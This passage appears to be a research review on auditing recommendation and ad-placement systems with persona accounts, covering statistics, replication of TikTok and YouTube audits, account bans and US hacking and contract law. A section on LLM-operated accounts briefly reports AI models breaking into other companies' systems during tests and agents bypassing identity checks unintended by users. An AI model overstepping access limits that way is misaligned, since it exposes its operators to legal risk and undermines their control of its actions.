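Running the same ten accounts for ten times as long adds almost no information. With this correlation, ten accounts can never provide more information than 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 independent items, however long they run. Adding more accounts helps a great deal, although 50 items per account may be too few for the platform to personalize anything.

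The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. In the 16 pairs of identical accounts that Sabri and colleagues ran in their first experiment, the variance in the share of ads was nearly four times what it would be with independent videos. That implies a correlation of only about 0.002. At that value, ten accounts with 500 items each could rule out rates above 0.12%. Pairings probably cluster more than ads in general, because they depend on an account's interests, but nobody has published a figure. An audit that finds no pairings can't estimate the correlation from its own data, so it must take a value from an earlier study and should show the result for several values.

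A null result also means little if the platform never learned the persona's interest. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* tested for this with a method that other auditors could copy. Its software requested recommendations from TikTok, read the first ten video identifiers, and ended the session immediately, so the researchers could see what TikTok would recommend without giving it much new behaviour to learn from.

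### Who decides what counts as risky

Lift depends on labels for both the ads and the content, and commercial raters often disagree about the content. Advertisers pay brand-safety services to judge whether a page is fit to carry their ads. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) compared DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Oracle, three of the largest. The services disagreed on whether an article was safe in 23% of cases where two had rated it and 42% of cases where all three had.

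Those percentages overstate how well the services agree, because raters who call most articles safe will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, and treat 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The three pairs of services scored between 0.19 and 0.53.

Some of the disagreement reflects different definitions, as Integral Ad Science considers 29 categories and Oracle 10. But the services also disagreed within a category. Of the 31 articles that either Oracle or Integral Ad Science had flagged for hate speech, the other service disagreed on 27. Some ratings were wrong. Integral Ad Science rated an article about a Samsung phone update high-risk for drugs, and DoubleVerify didn't flag a report of nine deaths from exploding pagers for death or injury. News articles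 may be harder to rate than some other material, but a platform that announces that 99% of its ads appear beside safe content should at least name the service that rated that content.

Random labelling errors usually make a real lift look smaller. In the example with a lift of 2.5, suppose the labels for ads are perfect but the labeller gets 10% of the videos wrong in each direction. It will label 26% of videos risky instead of 20%, so we would expect pairings by chance in 2.6% of positions. The observed rate happens to stay at 5%, because the pairings it misses and the ones it wrongly adds cancel out, so the lift falls to 1.9. With a rarer kind of video, the lift would shrink more, since false alarms would outnumber real cases.

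Labelling errors that depend on an item's surroundings can create the appearance of a lift where there is none. A model given a screenshot with both a weight-loss ad and the previous video may be more likely to label the video as dieting content. The labeller should judge each item separately, without knowing what appeared next to it or which account it came from.

The TikTok study of minors has a related weakness. Solarova and colleagues checked their model on a sample with up to five videos of each type per account, so its accuracy of about 90% doesn't measure how well it works on a typical feed, where four in five videos contain no advertising. If the model mistook 5% of the roughly 5,700 ordinary videos for undisclosed ads, it would add about 290 false ones to a category that contains only 751. Most of each account's feed was probably on the account's topic, so most of the false ads would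 be too, and they would count as evidence of profiling. The hand-checked errors showed no obvious bias of this kind, but checking a larger random sample of ordinary videos would settle the question.

### Pairings with other causes

Ads can appear beside harmful content without personalization. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) studied "dark pooling", in which unrelated websites sell advertising space under one seller's identity. An advertiser may think it is buying space on a respectable site when its ad will appear on a misinformation site in the same pool. The researchers visited 669 misinformation sites ten times each and found ads from 55 well-known brands, including Nike and Microsoft. More than half of the sites in a dark pool carried such ads, compared with less than a third of the others. This is only a correlation, since sites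 that join pools may differ in other ways, but pooling can clearly produce a harmful pairing regardless of who the reader is.

Vekaria and colleagues wrote to the 55 brands, and 11 replied. Eight said they hadn't known about the ads or intended them, and four said they had been using a brand-safety service that failed to prevent the placement.

Personas don't remove this problem unless the auditor compares them. In *Before & After*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) examined whether misinformation sites still earned ad money after the European Union's 2022 code of practice on disinformation, whose signatories had promised to cut off that income. They built six browsing profiles, a man and a woman in each of the Netherlands, Greece and the United States, plus a seventh with no history. Across the seven profiles, they found ads from a total of 2,480 advertisers, including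 23 Fortune 500 companies, on 392 misinformation sites.

Some ads seemed to target particular personas. The American woman saw ads for one wedding-dress shop on 80 of the sites, and the Greek man saw ads for the retailer Temu on 86. Papadogiannakis and colleagues think ad networks probably expected these ads to interest the user. That is plausible, but the shop may have been advertising to everyone that month. The profile with no history could have served as a control, but they reported only combined totals for all seven profiles. They also had no comparison group of ordinary websites, because they wanted to know whether the ads had disappeared, which doesn't require one. Their study therefore shows that the pairings occur, but not whether personalization causes them.

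On social media, the main alternative to the platform's algorithm as an explanation for why someone sees an ad is the advertiser's choice of audience. To account for this, the study of problematic ads on Facebook separately analyzed ads that advertisers had left open to all American adults. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), an audit of Facebook's ad controls, reports that Meta has since encouraged advertisers to let its AI make more of the choice.

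The same audit found that telling Facebook to show fewer ads on a topic was ineffective. So if an auditor switched off a platform's ad settings to test whether personalization was to blame, and the pairings continued, the auditor wouldn't know whether they had another cause or the change in settings had no effect.

An auditor can get stronger evidence by buying ads. In the "paired ads" method that Solarova and colleagues describe, the researcher runs two different ads at the same time for the same audience and compares who receives them. Because the researcher requested the same audience for both ads, any difference in delivery comes from the platform. The method shows who gets an ad but not what appears beside it, so it would complement persona accounts rather than replace them.

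### What would settle attribution

A convincing audit of pairings would test each explanation with its own comparison.

| Possible cause of the pairing | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The account's real feed against the same feed with its ads shuffled |
| Both becoming more common late in a session | The same shuffle within short stretches of the session |
| Placement that works the same way for everyone | The persona account's lift against a control account's |
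| The user's behaviour | Accounts with the same details but different policies |
| The user's signals | Accounts with the same policy but different details |
| The advertiser's targeting | Ads that the auditor buys for an unrestricted audience |

The audit would compare four groups of accounts, like the four cells in the example of the girl and the man. The auditor would assign accounts to groups at random, run them all at the same time, and include several identical accounts in each group to measure the noise floor. Before starting, the auditor would publish the persona, the definition of a risky item, and how close two items must be in the feed to count as a pairing. For the main test, the auditor would shuffle the accounts' group labels rather than treat thousands of videos as independent.

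The number of accounts is manageable. Suppose the pairing rate typically varies by two percentage points between identical accounts, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect. Comparing two groups would take about 16 accounts in each. Testing for an interaction, meaning whether a signal matters more for one kind of behaviour than another, would take about 32 accounts in each of the four groups, or 128 in total. That is more than most audits of TikTok have used but far fewer than the 826 run on X.

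If the persona's pairing rate clearly exceeded the controls' in such an experiment, personalization would have caused the extra pairings. The result would apply only to what that platform delivered to that persona at that time.

Outsiders would struggle to tell which part of the platform was responsible. The ad system might read the user's history directly, or use an interest label that another system had assigned. The platform could find out by replaying the same ad slot with the history removed, then with the neighbouring video removed, and checking whether the ad system still chose the same ad. A regulator with access to the company's systems could ask for that test.

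## Do the findings repeat?

Even a carefully attributed result comes from one platform over a few days or weeks. To test whether it repeats, an auditor can rerun the same audit immediately with new accounts, rerun it a year later, or run a slightly different audit. If the immediate rerun doesn't reproduce the finding, the original was probably noise. If the later rerun doesn't, the platform, its content or the auditor's own software may have changed. If the slightly different audit gives a different result, at least one of the findings depends on a design choice that the auditor may have thought unimportant.

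### Repeating an audit immediately

In January and February 2025, Matej Mosnar and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia ran 17 experiments for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. They repeated four of them shortly afterwards with new accounts and found no significant differences.

The overall pattern repeated, even though the feeds mostly contained different videos. The team compared videos by dividing the number of hashtags they shared by the number of different hashtags between them, so two videos that shared 2 out of 10 hashtags scored 20%. By this measure, the feeds of control accounts that had behaved identically were only 11% similar on average, and individual pairs ranged from 2% to 28%.

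Overall shares can also differ between identical accounts. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, started two bots with the same interest in gaming on the same day in June 2024. About a week later, gaming videos made up 55% of one bot's feed and 66% of the other's. Food videos made up less than 3% of both feeds, so either bot alone would have shown that TikTok had responded to the interest in gaming. But an auditor with one bot per topic couldn't have told whether an 11-point gap between two topics reflected a difference between the topics or just variation between identical bots.

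Gallagher, Cooper and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem on YouTube in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, which compared accounts set up as a male and a female teenager, and as a 13-year-old and a 30-year-old. On average, 56% of the videos recommended to each account never appeared on the homepage of the account it was paired with. Two identical accounts might have differed just as much, but the study didn't include any, so the researchers were right not to attribute the difference to age or gender.

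### Repeating it more than three years later

Mosnar and colleagues set out to repeat older work, mainly Boeker and Urman's *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), whose data was more than three and a half years old by then, and the bot experiments of Vombatkere and colleagues. They also borrowed a way of comparing hashtags from a third TikTok study.

In each experiment, the team ran two bots at the same time. One was a control and the other differed in a single respect, such as its location, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked them or followed their creators. The bots watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

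Getting this to work took five months and roughly nine person-months of labour. The code from one study lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. Neither paper gave every detail needed, such as how long a bot should watch a video. Boeker and Urman's bots were programmed to show interest in a sports event from the time of their study, which TikTok was unlikely to recommend in 2025. TikTok had also added more livestreams and ads, and it changed the structure of its web pages several times while the team was working.

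| | Earlier studies | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest signal | Following a creator | Watching, then following |
| Effect of watching for longer | Little gain beyond 75% of a video | Large gain when the bot watched a video four times over |
| Similarity between feeds of identical bots | 35% | About 10% |
| Share of the feed that matched the bot's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

The first three rows suggest that TikTok's algorithm had changed a lot, but the evidence for the first row is weaker than it looks. The team used European data-protection law to request the bots' records from TikTok. The list of videos the bots had watched was almost exactly right, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

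TikTok may therefore have ignored most of the bots' likes and follows. In that case, the experiment compared an action that TikTok counted with two that it didn't, and watching would have had the largest effect even if the algorithm hadn't changed. The records don't prove this, since a recommender could use data that the company leaves out of its exports. Later audits from the same institute also used TikTok's website, but their accounts watched matching videos in full as well as liking them, so TikTok still had viewing data to use.

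The results also depended on the metric. One metric was the average number of views per video, which should fall if a feed becomes more niche as TikTok personalizes it. When bots watched randomly chosen videos for longer, this average fell by 2%, compared with 38% for their controls, which would suggest that the extra watching reduced personalization. By the hashtag measure, watching was the strongest signal, though that ranking depends on shifts of only about two percentage points.

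The measured effect of location also depends on how similarity is defined. With the strict hashtag measure, feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. The team then tried a looser measure, which counts two videos as similar if they share a single hashtag or part of one. By that measure, similarity was about 65% between most countries and 80–90% within the United States. Auditors working from the same videos could therefore report that location transforms the feed or that it makes only a moderate difference, depending on the measure they chose.

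The choice of interest also affected the results. Videos with the chosen hashtags, which covered broad subjects such as food and pets, made up about 36% of the feed. When the bots instead liked videos by 30 popular creators, videos by those creators made up only 6% of the feed.

### Changing the design

Chandio and colleagues studied such choices on YouTube by changing one part of an audit at a time. They ran crawls of both versions, synchronized to within a few seconds, and compared the differences between versions with the differences between identical crawls. Their results are best read as history because they describe the site before 2024.

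Replacing a mainstream seed video with an obscure one changed the average popularity of the recommendations by 1.5 or 2.9 million views, depending on the training videos. Replacing all 32 training videos changed it by 0.8 or 1.8 million. It made no detectable difference whether an account was logged in or YouTube recognized the browser only by its cookies. Watching 100%, 50%, 25% or 10% of each training video also made no detectable difference.

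The null results come from four crawls of each kind, so modest effects could have gone undetected. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of logging in ran from −0.9 to +1.0 million views.

Chandio and colleagues also discuss two audits that reached opposite conclusions about YouTube's political lean. They point out that the audits differed in how they maintained accounts, how much of each video the accounts watched and which seed videos they used. Their results suggest that only the choice of seed videos would have had much effect on the audits' conclusions.

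Lessons from one platform may not apply to another. *Uncovering the Interaction Equation* (Habib, Stoldt and colleagues, 2024) found that YouTube's homepage responded most to likes and watching, and Reddit's to the communities a user had joined. X responded at most moderately to any action, and most noticeably to follows. An auditor who learned on YouTube that watching 10% of a video was enough could ruin a TikTok audit by doing the same there.

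Study design also affects estimates of how strongly TikTok personalizes. Baumann and colleagues ran 42 bots between June and August 2024. TikTok began to recommend many more videos on a bot's interest after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for bots interested in both. The 2026 journal version, in *EPJ Data Science*, reports that rapid reinforcement typically happened within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. A repeat that stopped after 100 videos could therefore miss the effect even if it still existed.

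*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 accounts, which encountered over 80,000 videos. The table compares what the accounts in these audits did with what they received.

| Audit | Collected | Response to matching videos | Response to other videos | Share of feed that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | June–August 2024 | Liked, rewatched and followed the creator | Left after 5–10% | 52–67% |
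| Mosnar and colleagues | January–February 2025 | Watched for longer, or liked | Watched in full in most experiments | About 36% |
| Pecher and colleagues | September 2025 | Watched in full, liked and bookmarked | Left after 1–2 seconds | About 70% |

Differences between the audits are a simpler explanation for the last column than a large, temporary drop in TikTok's personalization in early 2025. The accounts in the middle row gave TikTok less information about their interests, because they usually watched videos to the end even if the videos didn't match those interests. That audit also identified matching videos by hashtag, while the other two used a language model.

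Pecher and colleagues found that one harmless hobby could greatly change the result. They seeded 32 accounts with both cooking and a divisive topic, and cooking videos filled almost all of the feeds. Another 32 accounts started with only the divisive topic but watched cooking videos when TikTok offered them. Over 15 days, with eight accounts per topic, this second group received 5,117 videos about US politics, 735 about the flat-earth theory, 126 about vaccines and 6 about climate change. An auditor who found that political videos accumulate would have been wrong to expect the same of vaccine videos. The results also suggest that audits using personas with a single interest may overstate what happens to people with several.

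### Which party did TikTok favour?

The sharpest conflict between TikTok audits concerns US politics. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) report 323 experiments in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. As the team describes in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, each account first watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that favoured their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats.

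Pecher and colleagues found the opposite lean in January 2026. They seeded four accounts equally with videos for and against right-wing politics, using search terms that praised or criticized Donald Trump. On a scale from +1 (all in favour) to −1 (all against), the feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, which means the share of these videos that opposed right-wing politics rose from about 85% to 90%.

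With just four accounts, the published p-value of about 2 in 10²² is possible only if the test treats many stretches of viewing as independent. Even if all four accounts leaned the same way, that would happen by chance one time in eight.

The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Each account in the 2024 study favoured one party, so the best comparison is with the eight accounts that Pecher and colleagues seeded with one political side in September 2025. Those accounts showed no significant difference between the sides. Pecher and colleagues also cite three earlier studies for a rightward drift on TikTok, but one of them was about the platform X.

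Events could explain much of what remains. In both periods, TikTok recommended a lot of criticism of whichever party held the White House, which was the Democrats in 2024 and the Republicans in January 2026. People may make and watch more videos attacking a sitting government. Ibrahim and colleagues found that likes, comments, shares and follower counts couldn't account for the skew in 2024, but they couldn't determine how much of it came from the mix of videos people were posting.

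The designs differed as well. The 2024 accounts ran on phones and watched everything in the feed, while the later ones ran in a browser and skipped whatever didn't match. Skipping the opposing side's videos many times a day could lead TikTok to stop recommending them, which could hide a modest skew, and eight accounts might be too few to detect one. In the 2024 study, the Republican training channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders, so the two groups of accounts started from somewhat different kinds of content.

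TikTok may also have changed its algorithm between the studies. But differences in events and design could explain the whole disagreement, so the disagreement is weak evidence that TikTok reversed a political bias. For *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 accounts around the same election and collected over 217,000 unique videos. If enough of those accounts had partisan interests, labeling their videos by Ibrahim and colleagues' rules would test the effect of design with events held nearly constant.

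### Why rare pairings are harder to repeat

All these studies measured common things, such as the share of a feed devoted to gaming. An ad beside a particular kind of video is much rarer, so a second audit will often fail to find it again even if the platform hasn't changed. The YouTube accounts run by Gallagher and colleagues each received between 12 and 54 ads in a month. If 1 in 100 ads formed a harmful pairing, the account with 54 ads would have about a 42% chance of receiving at least one. If an auditor ran that account for two such months, there would be about a 49% chance of finding a pairing in one month but not the other.

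More data reduces the effect of chance on an audit's results, but slowly. An audit might find 20 pairings and a repeat with the same number of ads only 10. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, even if every ad were independent, so the drop doesn't establish that the platform has halved the problem. Pairings that cluster within accounts would make such gaps more common.

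Ads also change faster than interests. A campaign may last two weeks, while people post dieting videos all year. Platforms usually sell each ad slot in an instant auction, so the winner depends on who else is bidding and how much budget they have left. Two identical accounts that open the app a minute apart can get different ads for reasons unrelated to either account.

Publishing a finding can keep auditors from repeating it. IBM suspended its advertising on X the day Media Matters reported that the company's ads had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. Anyone who looked for new IBM pairings after that would have found none, whether or not X had fixed anything. Platforms also have good reason to fix the exact example in a news story first. An auditor should therefore define a pairing by category, such as any weight-loss ad within two positions of a dieting video, rather than by brand or post.

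### When platforms remove the accounts

Platforms try to detect and ban bots because people use them for spam and political manipulation, and auditors lose accounts as a result. TikTok banned five of the bots run by Mosnar and colleagues during the study and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team had to give up there. In the 2024 election study, only 323 of 567 attempted experiments met the team's quality standard, partly because TikTok flagged accounts and partly because phones lost their connections. TikTok tightened its detection after 11 November, which ended the team's plans to study the period after the election. Pecher and colleagues, by contrast, lost none of their 68 accounts.

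These losses are especially damaging when they fall on one group. Baumann and colleagues wanted bots with no interests as a neutral baseline, but TikTok removed them. Most of the 15 later bans in the Slovak study also hit accounts in experiments that involved only watching. Audits often use accounts that do little besides watch as controls. If TikTok removes more of these accounts, the remaining controls may no longer be comparable with the personas. Mosnar and colleagues suspected another cause for the bans, since some of their internet connections came from a different country than the provider had stated.

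A platform could also show a suspected bot an unusual feed without banning it, which would be harder to notice. Auditors should report how many accounts each group lost and when, and check whether the result changes if they also drop the partner of every lost account. Comparing the remaining accounts' feeds with those of real volunteers would help reveal special treatment. Platforms could remove most of the problem by letting approved researchers register their test accounts, provided the recommendation system couldn't identify them.

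### A protocol for repeatable audits

An audit would be much easier to repeat if the researchers took the following steps:

1. Before collecting data, they preregister the audit, including the script and how large a difference would count as a failure to repeat.
2. They run controls, including identical accounts, at the same time as the personas.
3. They repeat the whole audit with new accounts before announcing the result.
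4. They save every recommendation, action and screenshot, and request the platform's own records of each account.
5. They release the code and logs, restricting access to material that could identify people or spread harm.
6. They schedule further runs in advance, for example once a month for a year. When the script needs an update, they run the old and new versions side by side once, if the old one still works.

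Much of this can already be done. KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) describes the system that the Slovak institute built after struggling with other people's code. The system keeps the definition of an experiment separate from the software that operates each website, so when TikTok moves a button, the team can repair the software without changing the experiment. Each account runs in an isolated environment, and the system takes a screenshot every second. The institute has released the analysis code and data from two of its audits, though the data is for research use only.

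Screenshots are particularly valuable because they let a later team apply its own labels to the old feeds. If Boeker and Urman's feeds had been available as screenshots, Mosnar and colleagues could have measured both periods the same way and seen how much of the change came from the metric.

### A fix, a change or an error

Suppose auditors find weight-loss ads beside dieting videos in March and report this to the platform, then find none in a repeat audit in September. The platform will probably say that it has fixed the problem or that there never was one. An auditor could tell most of the possible explanations apart using the March records and a well-documented repeat.

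| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The March labels were wrong | The pairings disappear when somebody else labels the March screenshots |
| The March result was a fluke | New accounts failed to find the pairings in March too |
| The September repeat didn't work | The September accounts received few dieting videos, or the platform's records lack their activity |
| The campaign ended | Weight-loss ads have become rare in every feed, including the controls' |
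| The platform stopped matching the ads to the videos | Both still appear, but together only as often as chance predicts |
| The platform now keeps them apart | Both still appear, but together much less often than chance predicts |

The last two rows describe improvements for the user, but they may not be deliberate, since a routine update to the ad system could have the same effect as a fix. Monthly runs would help by showing when the pairings stopped. If they stopped within days of the report, while similar unreported pairings continued, a targeted patch would be the most likely explanation. To make that comparison, the auditor would have to withhold some findings for a few weeks, and users would keep seeing those pairings in the meantime.

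Only the platform's internal records could prove that it intended the change. A regulator could request the dated log of changes to the ad system and check whether any were meant to separate these ads from these videos.

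## What the law allows

An auditor who repeats a test every month has to open new false accounts each time, which most large platforms forbid in their terms of service. In the United States, the auditor could be prosecuted under the federal hacking law, or sued for breach of contract or over the published results. The risk of prosecution has shrunk since 2020, but lawsuits over published results have cost one auditor millions of dollars. European law gives some researchers a right to platforms' data, but it does not clearly allow them to pose as users.

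### Hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Congress wrote the original 1984 law with break-ins in mind. But if a website's terms of service determined who had authorization, anyone who signed up under a false name could be committing a crime. Sandvig and colleagues preferred volunteers to sock puppets in 2014 for this reason.

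Two years later, Christian Sandvig, three other researchers and a journalism nonprofit sued the government over the law. By the time of the ruling, only the computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University still had a live claim. They planned to post fictitious job seekers and jobs on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, then test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They would label every profile and posting as fake so that nobody wasted time on them. Mislove testified that he worried about exposing his students to prosecution. A Justice Department official didn't expect such a prosecution but wouldn't call it impossible.

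In March 2020, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that violating a consumer website's terms of service isn't by itself a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that terms are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they don't give people fair warning. Treating violations as crimes would also risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Bates concluded that people access a computer without authorization only if they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password that protects somebody else's information. Wilson and Mislove wouldn't bypass one, because they would log in with usernames and passwords they had created themselves. Bates dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research.

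The decision isn't binding on courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen (2020) points out, and Bates left open two questions that matter to auditors. He didn't decide whether using false or borrowed business documents to get into private parts of a site is legal. An auditor who uses another person's identity document to pass an age check would face a similar question. He also didn't decide what happens after a platform sends a cease-and-desist letter, but he quoted an earlier appeals court decision that a person can violate the CFAA once a company has explicitly revoked permission. An auditor who opens new accounts after receiving such a letter is therefore taking a much bigger risk than one who has only ignored the terms. The risk after an automatic ban is less clear, because the platform may close an account without telling the researcher to stay away.

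The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. By six votes to three, the Court held that people exceed authorized access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, and an improper purpose isn't enough to violate the CFAA, as the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains. This helps auditors, since a persona account receives only the feed the platform shows it.

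However, in a footnote the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can make something off-limits or contracts and policies can too. In *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, the security expert Schneier (2021) found this confusing because he thought the rest of the opinion had answered the question. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* argues that researchers have less to worry about than before because the Court's reasoning points to a narrow reading of the law.

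In May 2022 the Justice Department also told federal prosecutors not to charge people merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, or for using a pseudonym on a social network that bans pseudonyms. But the department can withdraw that policy, and the policy doesn't stop companies from bringing civil claims under the CFAA.

### Accounts that a language model operates

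When an LLM runs an account, it may be unclear who is accessing the website. Amazon raised this issue when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an agent that can shop for its users. A trial court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August 2026 because it found Amazon unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking law. The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

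This ruling treats a person, not the software, as accessing the site, though Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that it can be hard to tell which person. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that in Perplexity's case it was the user, not the company. This helps companies that make agents more than it helps auditors, because a researcher who has a language model run 80 accounts is the user, and so is probably the person accessing the site.

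The agent might also do something the researcher never intended, such as bypassing an identity check. The CFAA covers only intentional access. Techdirt gives this as one reason OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to face charges over models that broke into other companies' systems during tests. An auditor would be unwise to rely on that argument. It would be safer to have a person register each account and to have the software stop at any verification screen.

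### Breach of contract

Neither *Sandvig* nor *Van Buren* protects an auditor from contract claims. Anyone who opens an account normally agrees to the platform's terms. If those terms require true information, an auditor breaches them by giving a persona account false details, such as an invented birth date. The platform can close the account and could sue.

A platform that sues an auditor for breach of contract might not win much money. Contract damages are meant to put a company where it would have been if the other side had kept the agreement, and a sock-puppet account that scrolls for an hour a day costs a platform almost nothing. Platforms lose far more when advertisers read the results and leave.

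X tried to recover that kind of loss from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that tested TikTok with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Its lawsuit, filed in July 2023, concerned other research that didn't use personas. The group had collected posts from ten reinstated accounts with a scraping program, which X's terms prohibited, and estimated that the accounts would earn X up to $19 million a year in advertising. It had also used another organization's login to search X's data on Brandwatch, a social media analysis service. X said that companies had stopped advertising because of the group's publications, costing it at least tens of millions of dollars.

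A federal judge in California dismissed X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate in March 2024. FindLaw's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* reproduces the order, in which he wrote, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X had conceded at a hearing that it hadn't alleged any damages it would have suffered if the group had scraped the posts but published nothing. The lost advertising didn't follow directly from the scraping. X also hadn't alleged that the group knew or should have known, when it opened its account in 2019, that scraping could cost X so much. The law professor Goldman calls this one of the most complex parts of the ruling in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*.

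The judge didn't decide whether the group had broken X's terms, or whether a ban on scraping is valid when it blocks research in the public interest. In a brief to the Ninth Circuit, the digital-rights group EFF (2024) argued that California law doesn't allow companies to enforce such bans against journalists and researchers. The appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026. One judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court hadn't published a ruling by early December.

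Even if the group wins, companies may solve the damages problem by rewriting their terms. In November 2024, X added a charge of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million posts in 24 hours. This wouldn't affect most persona audits, since even Morosini and colleagues' accounts judged far fewer posts in their entire study. But a platform could try to set a similar charge for each false account, though a court might refuse to enforce it if it bore no relation to the platform's likely loss.

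Federal copyright law offers auditors another possible defence. In May 2024, a second California judge dismissed X's claims against a company that scrapes public posts and sells tools for doing so. The law firm Skadden (2024) explains that he found that X's attempt to enforce its ban on scraping conflicted with copyright law. Users own most of the posts on X, so X can't use a contract to give itself a copyright owner's control over copying. This reasoning could help an auditor who records a feed, but it wouldn't help much against a ban on false accounts, because such a ban doesn't restrict copying.

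### Lawsuits over published results

X's case against Media Matters is a greater threat to auditors, because it could succeed even if opening the account was legal. X argues that Media Matters set up an unrepresentative test and damaged X's business by publishing the results. One of X's claims is business disparagement, which under Texas law requires a false and damaging statement, malice, and a specific financial loss.

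In August 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case because X "has properly pled its claims", according to Wccftech's *The “Thermonuclear Lawsuit” Lobbed By Elon Musk’s X Against Media Matters*. Judges must assume at this stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so he wasn't endorsing X's account of the test.

The court first scheduled the trial for April 2025, according to CNN's *Elon Musk’s X lawsuit against Media Matters scheduled for trial in April*, and then for 23 February 2026, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. The second date passed while the two sides were still disputing evidence. In April 2026 the court ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process, according to Brewer's *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (2026). In July the court ordered X to hand over once-public posts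 that the company had deleted, but not posts that users had deleted themselves, according to Mealey's. The posts X deleted might help Media Matters show how much extremist material was on the platform.

X also obtained an order for the name and address of every Media Matters donor. The Knight First Amendment Institute urged an appeals court to reverse it, arguing that such disclosures discourage people from supporting groups that criticize powerful companies. The court put the order on hold in October 2024.

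The two lawsuits have gone so differently partly because of where X filed them. California's law against SLAPPs, lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues, lets defendants have weak claims thrown out early. The judge in the Center for Countering Digital Hate case ruled that the law covers gathering data for a report as well as publishing one. Texas has a similar law, but the federal appeals court that covers Texas decided in 2019 that it doesn't apply in federal court. Media Matters tried to move its case to California, but the Texas judge ruled that it had waived any right to do so, according to Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*.

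X has also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. A California judge blocked those cases at Media Matters' request, but the Ninth Circuit overturned the order because the group had waited too long to ask for it (Bloomberg Law, *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters*, 2025).

Media Matters' lawyers say the litigation has cost the group millions of dollars and led it to lay off more than a dozen people, according to WBHM's *Media Matters sues Elon Musk's X over 'libel tourism' legal assault*. Musk also targeted the advertising body whose safety standard X cited in its complaint, and that body closed in August 2024, Fortune (2024) reports. A platform can therefore seriously harm an auditor without winning in court. A university with its own lawyers might survive a lawsuit that could close a small nonprofit.

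Government investigations can add to the pressure. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, began investigating Media Matters. That August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily blocked the inquiry after finding evidence of "retaliatory animus", according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). The case was still open in February 2026, when civil-liberties groups filed a brief supporting Media Matters, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

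X concedes that the pairings were real, so a claim of falsehood has to rest mainly on what readers would infer about how often they happened. Disclosing the full method weakens that argument. It may not prevent a lawsuit, but it should make one harder to win.

### Why platforms ban false accounts

Platforms have good reasons for these bans. Scammers, spammers and political manipulators rely on false accounts, and a platform usually can't tell from an account's activity whether it belongs to a fraudster or a researcher. On a hiring site, a fake applicant can waste an employer's time even if nobody intends any harm. If a platform exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, fraudsters would make the same claim.

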